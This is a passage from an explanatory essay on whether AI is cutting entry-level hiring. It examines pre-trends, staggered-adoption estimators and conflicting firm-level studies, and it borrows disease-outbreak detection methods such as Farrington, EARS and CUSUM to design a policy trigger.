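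This seems to contradict the second row of the table above, where holding interest-rate sensitivity constant changed nothing. But the two tests measure the response to interest rates differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on ratings of each occupation's sensitivity that other researchers estimated from events before 2020. Those ratings mostly reflect construction, manufacturing and similar work, and the economists concede that the ratings may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. Their test is therefore probably too weak to rule out interest rates as a cause. Frank and colleagues instead estimate from the data how exposed jobs respond to rates. Because rates and AI use both rose after early 2022, their model may attribute some of AI's effect to interest rates, and so probably overstates the role of rates.

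Unemployment claims also miss many of the graduates at the centre of the dispute, since people who have never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore tracked graduates' first jobs on LinkedIn. Before ChatGPT existed, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which points to a broad problem for graduates.

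The most recent data give more support to AI as the cause. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates poorly explained a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. Their August revision adds that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that with additional controls the decline among entry-level workers only becomes notable in 2024. By then AI models were much better and many more firms used them. One plausible reading is that interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring started the decline, and AI contributed increasingly from 2024 onwards.

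The fall is also concentrated where people use AI to replace work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work through them with its help. Each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22 to 25 year-olds, with a standard error of 1.8. Use of Claude as an assistant had no significant association with young workers' employment, and a slightly positive one for workers over 40. The economists argue that explanations based on interest rates or remote work do not predict this pattern. But Iscenko and Curto Millet cite earlier research which found that monetary policy hits workers in easily automated jobs especially hard, so routine work could be cut first whether the cause is AI or interest rates.

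How much the cause matters depends on the planned policy. A subsidy for hiring young people may help whether AI or interest rates reduced their hiring. Retraining people to leave exposed occupations helps only if those jobs are not coming back. If interest rates caused the gap, retraining could steer students away from occupations that will recover. The loss that retraining averts, which the cost-loss rule takes into account, therefore depends on the cause.

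### Pre-trends and how far to trust them

The early decline in postings is a pre-trend, meaning that the compared groups began to diverge before the supposed cause. Difference-in-differences assumes that the groups would have moved in parallel without AI, and a pre-trend undermines that assumption.

In the ADP records since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaking around mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has fallen by about 18 more points since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reason that a rebound from a pandemic boom should have stopped when the occupations returned to their old level. Because the fall continued for more than three years, they think it has a lasting cause.

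But the relative decline was about as fast before ChatGPT as after it: 13 points in roughly 29 months, or 0.45 points a month, compared with 18 points in 43 months, or 0.42 a month. Extending the trend from mid-2020 would have predicted a further fall of about 19 points by June 2026, which would leave none of the decline to attribute to AI. Comparing 2018 and 2019 with November 2022 would instead have shown no trend, so the full 18 points would be attributed to whatever came next. The second choice is reasonable if the pandemic boom was the only disturbance, but less so if demand for graduates was also weakening from 2022.

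Researchers often deal with this problem by testing whether the groups diverged significantly before the event, and proceed if they did not. The economist Jonathan Roth warned in *Pretest with Caution* (2022) that these tests often have low power. Suppose exposed occupations were losing 3 points a year for reasons unrelated to AI, and researchers had two years of earlier data, over which the drift would total 6 points. With a standard error of 4 points, similar to those in the ADP regressions, the usual test would detect that drift only 32 percent of the time. Over the 43 months after November 2022, the same drift would add up to almost 11 points, and researchers whose data had passed the test would attribute all of it to AI.

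Roth also showed that relying on the test can make the bias worse. When a drift is real, a study tends to pass the test because chance has hidden the drift in the early data, and the same chance errors distort the baseline for the later comparison. A law that required "no significant pre-trend" before a trigger could fire would, perversely, be easiest to satisfy with the smallest and noisiest datasets.

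Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed an alternative in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023). The analyst doesn't ask whether the groups were exactly parallel. Instead, the analyst assumes that any later drift was at most M times as large as the drift before the event, and reports every effect compatible with that. A rough version for the ADP gap takes the decline between mid-2020 and November 2022 as the earlier drift. At that pace the groups would have moved about 19 points apart in the following 43 months, so the range is

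effect = −18 ± (M × 19) points.

| Later drift allowed, as a multiple of the earlier one (M) | Effects compatible with the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | −18 |
| 0.5 | −28 to −8 |
| 1 | −37 to +1 |

The conclusion that something new happened after November 2022 holds only if M is below about 0.95. Sampling error would widen these ranges. The full method would too, because it uses the largest movement between any two consecutive periods, and the pandemic boom probably pushed the groups apart faster than the later decline brought them back. People can defend a low M if they think the pandemic was a unique event, but those who think graduate hiring was in long-term trouble will want a high one. A legislature can at least choose M before the next reading arrives, so that both sides know what evidence would start the program.

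### The payroll sample and the rest of the country

To justify a national policy, the gap must also exist nationally. In the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, the estimated difference between the most and least exposed fifths is −2.2 points from 2022 to 2024 (95 percent interval −5.5 to +1.1), compared with −13.2 in the ADP data. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, barely changes the survey estimate.

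The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is −23 points in ADP and −21 in the survey. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. ADP's sample has more employers from the first group of industries and fewer from the second. Some of the discrepancy comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents, and an unweighted count of respondents gives −4.7 points. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, in which case the payroll gap would partly measure those moves.

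A trigger designer therefore has to trade off speed, representativeness and sample size. The payroll data arrive monthly but over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. The American Community Survey represents the country, but in August 2026 the latest data Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use were from 2024. The monthly household survey is quick and representative, but in a typical month it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25.

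Even a large gap among young workers barely affects the national totals. Atkinson and Yamco's upper limit on the rise in unemployment is only 0.1 percentage points because people aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labor force. SIEPR reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A trigger based on the difference between those two groups would have stayed off while the payroll gap opened.

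Atkinson and Yamco also provide some evidence against a purely cyclical explanation. The rate at which young people entering the labor market found work in the most exposed occupations has dropped more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, a pattern they did not find to be typical of earlier business cycles. In another Dallas Fed analysis, economists compared job postings within the same industry, which removes much of the effect of interest rates on particular sectors. By early 2025, postings had fallen about 8 percent more for occupations whose share of automatable tasks was 10 percentage points higher.

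In a review that covers the 2025 version of the Stanford study, Brookings judged the research on AI and labor demand inconclusive and called claims of harm to particular groups premature. It noted that researchers disagree on how to measure exposure, and that exposed occupations also differ from others in pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work and reliance on immigrant workers. Brookings is right that nobody has proved AI is responsible, but an inexpensive policy measure requires much less than proof, and the gap has since widened. Brookings also warns that findings about current AI are weak signals about the future because the technology changes so quickly. The exposure ratings have the same problem because they date from 2023. If today's models can do work that was rated safe then, AI may already be affecting the comparison group, and the measured gap would understate its effect.

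In a newer estimate covering white-collar workers of all ages, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to start after serving as commerce secretary, find that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring, and caution that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring may have contributed.

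The 1.5 million estimate depends heavily on the years used for the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the growth rate of 2015 to 2019 instead, for a somewhat different set of white-collar jobs, and estimated a shortfall of about 3 million. The trend from 2005 has a lower growth rate because it includes the Great Recession. A law that released retraining money once the shortfall passed 2 million jobs would already have released it under the 2015 to 2019 baseline, but not under the one from 2005.

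## Firms that adopt AI at different dates

Comparing firms can show whether the employers who stopped hiring young people are the ones using AI, which comparing occupations can't do. Higher interest rates would reduce junior hiring at software companies with and without AI, so they are less likely to explain a difference between the two groups. If AI is replacing junior staff, the job losses should occur mainly at firms that have adopted it. Two large studies made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions.

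### Junior jobs at American and Danish adopters

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) follows 281,000 US firms from 2015 to March 2025, using LinkedIn profiles and almost 200 million job postings. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. To find these advertisements, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched the postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to separate real integration jobs from passing mentions. The latest version, from May 2026, identifies 10,433 adopters, which make up 3.7 percent of the firms but 16 percent of employment.

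Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it had fallen about 9 percent relative to non-adopters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. When the economists compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and allowed for industry trends, they again found a relative fall of about 9 percent. At adopters, junior employment fell most in occupations highly exposed to AI.

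The fall came from reduced hiring. Relative to non-adopters, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. The paper describes the drop in hiring as a reduction of about 80 percent, based on 5.06 hires per quarter. That base is close to the average for all firms in the sample, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters average about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the reduction is probably closer to 25 percent.

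For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching, and they linked the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use. Total hours at their workplaces did not change relative to other workplaces, and the confidence interval rules out an effect larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release.

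Early-career employment fell in several of the Danish occupations, but no faster where employers encouraged chatbots. Early-career workers hold about 8 percent of the jobs, and the confidence interval rules out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in that share. Even if every encouraging workplace had seen a fall that large, the total effect would be 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The overall fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption at these workplaces can explain less than a quarter of it.

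A third of a point is about 4 percent of early-career jobs, so a 9 percent fall at Danish adopters should have shown up in the data. But the two studies measure different things. A firm that hires a specialist to rebuild its work around AI has probably gone further than one that tells its staff they may use a chatbot. Even so, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect at employers that encouraged chatbot use, trained their staff and provided their own chatbot. Both data sets end by March 2025, so neither covers the much more capable AI systems released since.

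The Danish pay records also show why economists compare changes rather than levels. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots, and who did so, earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. The whole difference existed before chatbots arrived.

### How a growing effect can disappear

American firms adopted AI at very different times. About 30 a month posted their first integration job before 2023, and about 400 a month did so through 2024. The standard tool for such data is a two-way fixed effects regression:

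jobs at firm i in period t = αᵢ + λₜ + β × Dᵢₜ + chance

Here αᵢ is the firm's usual level of employment, λₜ is whatever affects all firms in that period, and Dᵢₜ is 1 once the firm has adopted AI and 0 before. The coefficient β is supposed to be the effect of adoption.

If all adopters start in the same period, β is an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. If they start at different times, β is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups in the data, as Andrew Goodman-Bacon proved in 2021. Some of those comparisons use firms that have already adopted AI as the control group for firms that adopt later. If the early adopters are still losing jobs because of AI, the regression treats their losses as the normal trend.

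Take two firms that would each have kept 100 junior jobs without AI. One adopts in period 2 and the other in period 3.

| Junior jobs | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Late adopter | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Between periods 1 and 2, the early adopter loses 5 jobs and the late adopter, which has no AI yet, loses none. This clean comparison gives the correct effect, −5. Between periods 2 and 3, the late adopter adopts AI and loses 5 jobs, but the control group is now the early adopter, which loses another 10. This contaminated comparison gives −5 − (−10), or +5, as if AI had created jobs. The regression weights the two comparisons equally here, so β is 0. The true effects are −5 in period 2 and −15 in period 3 at the early adopter, and −5 in period 3 at the late adopter, an average of −8.3.

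The same result comes from writing β in terms of the true effects:

β = (early adopter, period 2) − ½ × (early adopter, period 3) + ½ × (late adopter, period 3)

β = −5 + 7.5 − 2.5 = 0

Because of the minus sign, each extra job the early adopter loses in period 3 raises the estimate by half a job. If it had lost 20 jobs by then instead of 15, β would be +2.5. If its loss had stayed at 5, both comparisons would have given −5 and the regression would have given the correct estimate. The method therefore fails when the effect grows over time, as most people expect AI's effect to do.

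Firms that never adopt AI reduce the problem because they provide clean comparisons in every period. Suppose we add some to the example, each with a steady 100 junior jobs.

| Firms that never adopt | Regression estimate | True average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8.3 |
| 1 | −5.0 | −8.3 |
| 2 | −6.0 | −8.3 |
| 52 | −7.4 | −8.3 |

The last row has 26 non-adopters for each adopter, about the ratio in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. At that ratio, contamination is almost gone, and most of the remaining error arises because the regression gives too much weight to the late adopter's small first loss. The flaw would therefore cause little error in their sample, but a large error in an industry where nearly every firm has adopted.

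Their 9 percent estimate avoids the problem in another way, by comparing a fixed group of adopters with a fixed group of non-adopters each quarter, regardless of when each firm adopted. Humlum and Vestergaard also used a single starting date, November 2022, because their survey did not record when people began using chatbots. The drawback of a single date is that it groups firms that have used AI for two years with firms that have used it for two months.

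### Three ways to avoid the bad comparisons

Econometricians have since developed estimators that never use a firm already affected by AI as a control. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method builds the answer from small pieces:

1. Put firms into groups by the period in which they adopted.
2. For each group and each later period, calculate the change in jobs since the last period before adoption.
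3. Subtract the change over the same periods among firms that have still not adopted.
4. Average the results, for example over all groups or by time since adoption.

With one firm that never adopts in the example, the pieces are −5 and −15 for the early adopter and −5 for the late one. They average −8.3, the true figure. Hosseini and Lichtinger used this method to trace junior employment around each firm's adoption date. They found no significant difference in the eight quarters before adoption. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after adoption and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters.

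Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham examined the event study, the usual regression for tracing an effect by time since adoption. When the effect differs between early and late adopters, the estimate for a given quarter after adoption can include effects from other quarters, and even the estimates for the quarters before adoption can be wrong. They instead estimate a separate path for each group of firms that adopted at the same time, using firms that never adopt as the control, and then average the paths, weighted by the number of firms in each group. In the example, the effect is −5 in the period of adoption, averaged over both firms, and −15 one period later, based on the early adopter alone.

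Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess instead predict what would have happened without AI. They estimate the firm and period levels, αᵢ and λₜ, using only observations from before adoption and from firms that never adopt. From those levels, they predict the number of jobs at every adopter in every later period. They subtract the prediction from the actual number to get an effect for each firm and period, and the analyst can average these effects in any way. The prediction in the example is always 100, so the effects are again −5, −15 and −5.

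These estimators are less precise than the regression because they discard the contaminated comparisons. If the job counts in the three-firm example contain independent chance errors of the same size, the standard error of the average effect is about 9 percent larger with the first two methods than with the regression, and 8 percent larger with the third. That loss of precision is acceptable here because the regression estimates the wrong number.

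The third method, often called imputation, has a larger advantage in precision when there is a long history before adoption. Callaway and Sant'Anna's standard version measures each change from a single period, so chance variation in that period affects every later estimate. Imputation averages over all the periods before adoption. With one adopter, one control and eight earlier quarters of independent noise, its standard error is 25% smaller. But employment is usually persistent, so a firm's size two years ago may add little information beyond its size last quarter. With a long history, imputation also relies on the groups having moved in parallel throughout, which would be a strong assumption for the pandemic years.

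None of the three methods works once every firm has adopted AI. In the original two-firm example, no firm is left without AI in period 3, so the methods can recover only the period 2 effect of −5. Estimates get worse well before that point. If a simple comparison starts with 1,000 adopters and 1,000 controls, and the number of controls then falls to 50, its standard error more than triples. The remaining controls may also be unusual firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026 and finds that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used AI, so a large bank that still avoids it in 2028 may have unusual reasons.

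### Firms choose when to adopt

Better estimators remove bad comparisons between adoption dates, but they still assume that adopters would have followed the same path as non-adopters if they had not adopted AI. American adopters average 546 employees, compared with 108 for non-adopters. About half of adopters are in information and professional services, and about a fifth of non-adopters are. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to interest rates.

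Hosseini and Lichtinger checked how firms that later adopted AI had responded to surprise changes in monetary policy between 2015 and 2021, and found no sign that they cut jobs more than other firms after a tightening. This helps, but none of those surprises came during a rise in interest rates as steep as that of 2022 and 2023. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm removes anything that affects both equally, but a firm short of money may well stop hiring juniors first, and the comparison would not remove that effect.

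Another approach is to find a cause of adoption unrelated to the firm's own prospects. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, and uses the adoption rates of American peers to predict which European firms adopt AI. It estimates that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, with no adverse effect on employment. The method assumes that American adoption is related to European jobs only through AI, which would not hold if demand for software slumped worldwide.

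### Nobody agrees on which firms have adopted

Estimates of the share of American firms that use AI vary widely with the question asked. The Census survey puts it at 18 percent, or 32 percent when larger employers count for more. In a study described by the Atlanta Fed (2026), executives' answers put it at 78 percent. Hosseini and Lichtinger's figure of 3.7 percent is from an earlier date and uses a much stricter definition. They acknowledge that employees may use AI without a formal project. In Denmark, 41 percent of workers whose employers offered no encouragement, tool or training had still used a chatbot at work.

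Suppose AI reduces junior jobs by 10 percent at firms that use it, and 30 percent of the supposed non-adopters use it as much as the adopters do. Junior jobs across all the supposed non-adopters then fall by 3 percent on average, so the measured difference is only about 7 percent. This hidden use makes the effect look smaller but would not normally reverse its sign.

Yet changing the measure of adoption did reverse the sign of the estimated effect on employment. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) identified adopters from what 21,559 firms spent on AI through the payments company Ramp. Its workforce data come from Revelio Labs, which also supplied Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. Entry-level employment rose by 12 percent at the firms that spent most on AI, and total employment rose by about 10 percent. Employment did not change significantly at firms that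 spent little.

Selection is a likely reason for the contrast. Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses, and a growing company has more money for AI and more employees to buy it for. A company that hires an integration specialist may already have decided to employ fewer juniors. If a government wrote either definition of "adopter" into a trigger, it would be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, whether the trigger registers a 9 percent fall or a 12 percent rise.

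### Effects on firms before they adopt, or without adopting

Employers can also react to AI before they use it. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, found that British firms whose workforces were more exposed to AI hired fewer people after ChatGPT's release and employed fewer juniors. He suggested in an interview (Singh 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*) that this could all be because firms are uncertain whether they will need people in a few years. They may hold back on hiring now, even if AI has not yet replaced anyone.

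Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect the same, because junior jobs at adopters started to fall almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. At the beginning of 2023, only about one in twenty of the eventual adopters had posted an integration job. If every adopter had followed the path in their event study, a steady decline that reached 8 percent after eight quarters, junior employment across the whole group would have been only 1 or 2 percent lower by mid-2024. The measured fall was 9 percent. Hiring cuts before adoption could explain the difference, but the event study found no decline before adoption. The two results are hard to reconcile, so treating the event study as independent confirmation of the 9 percent would be unwise.

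Anticipation usually makes the estimated effect too small. If a firm cuts its junior staff from 100 to 96 in the year before it adopts AI and to 90 afterwards, a comparison that starts at adoption shows a loss of 6 when the full loss is 10. If firms that never adopt AI also freeze hiring, the comparison may show no loss. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes as a possible reason why early-career jobs fell in Denmark but did not fall faster at firms that adopted AI. These losses may also reverse once employers know what AI can do. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, report recent signs of recovery in job-finding among the American workers most exposed to AI. They think reduced uncertainty may be the reason.

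Competition can make a comparison of adopters with non-adopters show an effect that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Suppose an adopter expands by hiring 5 juniors away from a rival without AI. The comparison gives +10, although the total number of jobs has not changed. Now suppose the adopter cuts 5 junior jobs, lowers its prices, and takes enough business from the rival that the rival also cuts 5. The comparison gives 0, although 10 jobs have gone. Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because comparing two groups can't reveal a change common to both.

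Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such spillovers and found that the exposed occupations kept a stable 20 percent share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that 99.5 percent of workers who did not use chatbots reported no effect on their pay. They also argue that an adopter can affect its rivals through the market only if its own pay or employment changes, and they found no such change. That argument is fairly persuasive for Denmark up to 2024. It doesn't cover employers who stop hiring because of what they read about AI, and it would not apply to the United States if adopters there did cut junior jobs by 9 percent.

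Studying whole industries and occupations captures some of the movement between firms. Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, measured adoption by the share of job postings that ask for AI skills and matched it to workers in the government's household survey. Job-finding rates fell more for workers with high exposure and high adoption than for others, while job-loss rates hardly differed. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the level that persists without a recession, by about 0.2 percentage points. But comparing industries brings back other possible causes, such as interest rates, that comparing firms was meant to rule out.

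### A trigger that switches off as losses grow

Suppose a law pays for junior apprenticeships when the two-way regression shows a loss of at least 4 jobs per firm. For the original two firms, the regression gives −5 in period 2, so the payments begin. In period 3 it gives 0, so they stop, even though the number of junior jobs lost to AI has risen from 5 to 20. If the law had required two bad readings in a row, a common protection against false alarms, it would have paid nothing by period 3.

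This delays detection further, and more data can't fix the added delay. A larger sample would reduce the chance error around the estimate of 0, making officials more confident that nothing was happening. The failure is worst when the effect is growing fastest, so a designer who tested the rule on a sudden, constant loss would never see it.

Controlling for trends can also hide a growing effect. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that by December 2024, Danish chatbot users had moved into new occupations more than non-users had, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. When they allowed users a separate time trend, the estimate was 1.3 percent, partly, they note, because the trend absorbed some of the change. Their 2 percent limit on the effect on pay uses the same control, and without it the limit is 3 percent.

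Even an average free of contamination can understate the loss of jobs, because new adopters keep joining it. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's event study, a firm loses 8 percent of its junior jobs in the two years after it adopts AI. If all adopters followed that path, their average loss in early 2025 would be only about 3 percent, because so many adopted recently, and a trigger set at 5 percent would not have fired. The trigger could instead use the loss at a fixed time after adoption, which new adopters don't dilute. The loss would be easiest to detect after eight quarters, but the government would have to wait two years for each group of firms. Measuring it after four quarters would halve the wait, though the loss might be only half as large by then.

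A trigger that compares adopters with non-adopters works only while enough firms have not yet adopted AI. The law could set a minimum number of comparison firms. Below that number, officials would have to stop using the estimate and could not treat its absence as good news. The law could also require a count of junior jobs at all firms, because a hiring freeze across the whole economy would not show up as a difference between adopters and non-adopters.

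## How disease surveillance detects outbreaks

Public health agencies have run automatic triggers on noisy counts since the early 1990s. A computer compares the latest number of infections with the number expected and flags any disease whose count is too high. Statisticians have measured these systems' false alarms and delays by testing them on data with known outbreak start dates. No such measurements exist yet for a trigger based on AI's effects.

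### The Farrington method in England

Laboratories in England and Wales report infections to a national database that covers 3,303 types of organism. Some appear thousands of times a week and others once in twenty years, and nobody could tune a separate rule for each. The health agency therefore applies one method to all of them, devised by the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues. The original version works as follows:

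1. Take the counts from the same time of year in each of the past five years, using the seven weeks centred on the current one.
2. Fit a trend if there is evidence of one, giving less weight to unusually high counts, which may be old outbreaks.
3. Use the result to calculate the expected count for this week.
4. Set a limit that the count would exceed only 0.5 percent of the time without an outbreak.
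5. Score the week as (count − expected) ÷ (limit − expected), and flag the disease if the score is 1 or more.

If the expected count is 10 cases and the limit is 20, a week with 25 cases scores (25 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 1.5. Epidemiologists receive a list of flagged diseases with the highest scores at the top and decide which to investigate. The method never flags a disease with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks.

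Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, found that this version gave too many false alarms. It used too few past weeks, and it reduced the weight of any count more than about one standard deviation above expectation. Roughly one ordinary week in six is that high, so the method was discounting normal variation and setting its limits too low. The revision, published in full in 2013, uses every week of the past five years, adjusts for the season, and reduces the weight only of counts more than about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2016) explain in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* that it also leaves out the latest 26 weeks, because an outbreak already under way would otherwise raise the limit used to detect it.

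To measure the improvement, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) needed data with known outbreaks. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, they split twenty years of real counts for each disease into a normal part and an outbreak part, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added the two parts back together. In all, 959 diseases were common enough to test.

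| | Original method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak-free weeks flagged | 1.63% | 0.76% |
| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 51% |
| Outbreaks of seven weeks or more detected | 83% | 83% |
| Average delay for outbreaks of 11 weeks or more | 1.3 weeks | over 2.4 weeks |

Across the 959 diseases, the revision cut false flags from about 16 a week to 7, but it missed more short outbreaks and took more than a week longer to detect long ones. Public Health England, then the responsible agency, accepted this tradeoff and adopted the revised method. The agency's successor still runs the method every week, according to *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025).

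Neither version achieved the 0.5 percent false-flag rate that its limit was meant to give, and the original's rate was three times that. The agency can tolerate this because a false flag only takes an epidemiologist some time to review. A trigger that pays out money automatically has no such review, so it would need a much lower rate.

### The Early Aberration Reporting System

The Farrington method needs years of history. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for places that have almost none. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, describe its original purpose as short-term monitoring around events such as the Olympic Games. After the attacks of September 2001, health departments increasingly used it as a permanent system. It has three rules:

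- **C1** takes the average and standard deviation of the previous seven days, and fires if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average.
- **C2** does the same but skips the two most recent days, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise the limit.
- **C3** takes the C2 scores for today and the two days before, subtracts 1 from each, ignores negative results, and fires if the sum exceeds 2.

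Three days with C2 scores of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9 would not trigger a C2 alarm, but C3 would add 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to get 2.4, which is enough to trigger a C3 alarm.

Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) ran the rules on 56,000 artificial series in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*. C1 detected 60 percent of outbreaks, C2 71 percent and C3 82 percent. In series without outbreaks, C1 and C2 gave false alarms on 2.8 percent of days and C3 on 4.8 percent. At those rates, a health department watching one series would get a false alarm about every five weeks from C1 or C2 and about every three weeks from C3.

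A limit of three standard deviations should produce far fewer false alarms, about one in 740 days, if counts follow a bell curve. But that figure assumes the true average and standard deviation are known, and C1 estimates both from seven days. When those days are unusually quiet or steady, the limit is too low. Even if counts follow a bell curve exactly, estimating from seven days raises the false-alarm rate from 0.13 percent of days to about 1.5 percent, or one day in 65. The same would happen to an employment trigger that compared each month with the previous seven.

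*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested both systems on the same simulated weekly counts. About 6 percent of the weeks belonged to an outbreak.

| Method | Outbreak-free weeks flagged | Outbreaks detected | Flagged weeks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 58% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 57% | 45% |
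| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66% | 21% |
| EARS C2 | 8.5% | 68% | 25% |
| EARS C3 | 7.4% | 54% | 25% |

The comparison puts EARS at a slight disadvantage because its designers meant it for daily data. C1 flagged only 7 percent of quiet weeks, but quiet weeks were so much more common than outbreaks that about four in five of its alarms were false. Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that none of the 21 methods they tested was reliable enough to monitor a large system alone.

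### Why repeated tests end in a false alarm

A surveillance system repeats its test every day or week, so false alarms accumulate even if the error rate of each test is low. Suppose a government tests a monthly hiring figure at the 5 percent level and the underlying rate of hiring never changes. If the months are independent, the chance of getting through n months without a false alarm is 0.95ⁿ, which is 54 percent after one year, 5 percent after five years and 0.2 percent after ten. The average wait for a false alarm is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 months.

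If the government instead recalculates one p-value each month from all the data since the program began, false positives accumulate more slowly because the results overlap, but they still accumulate. The chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 19 percent after ten looks, 32 percent after fifty and 53 percent after a thousand, and it approaches certainty with enough looks.

A rule can keep its total chance of a false alarm below 5 percent forever, but only by becoming stricter over time. It would then take much longer to detect a change in year ten than in year one. For a trigger meant to run indefinitely, it makes more sense to choose how often false alarms may occur. Statisticians express this as the average run length, the average number of observations before the rule fires. They calculate it both for a series that hasn't changed, where it should be long, and for one that has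 shifted, where it should be short.

### Adding up small deviations

The Farrington method judges each week separately. As Salmon and colleagues point out, it can therefore miss an outbreak that begins with several slightly high weeks in a row. A hiring decline could easily begin that way too. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, suits such cases. Its one-sided version keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

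Here z(t) is this month's deviation from normal, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance subtracted every month. The total can't fall below zero, and the rule fires when the total exceeds a limit, h. In normal months z averages zero, so subtracting k brings the total back down. After a lasting shift larger than k, the total tends to climb.

In this invented example, z measures how far job starts have fallen below normal, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

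| Month | Deviation z | Calculation | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.5 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 2.4 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.4 + 1.3 − 0.5 | 4.2, fires |

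No single month is significant at the 5 percent level, even in a one-sided test, which needs a deviation of 1.645. But the last six months average 1.2 standard deviations below normal, which is hard to explain by chance. Month 8 was nearly normal and reduced the total only slightly. A rule that required several bad months in succession might have restarted its count there.

The allowance should be half the size of the shift that the designer most wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. This is because, if the data follow a bell curve, a reading of z is e^(z − 0.5) times as likely after a one-standard-deviation shift as with no shift. Multiplying these ratios over several months is the same as adding the exponents, which is what the CUSUM does. At the end of the example, the readings since month 5 are e^4.2, or about 67, times as likely under the shift as without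 it. That figure overstates the evidence, because the rule selects month 5 as the starting point using the same data.

### How long a CUSUM takes

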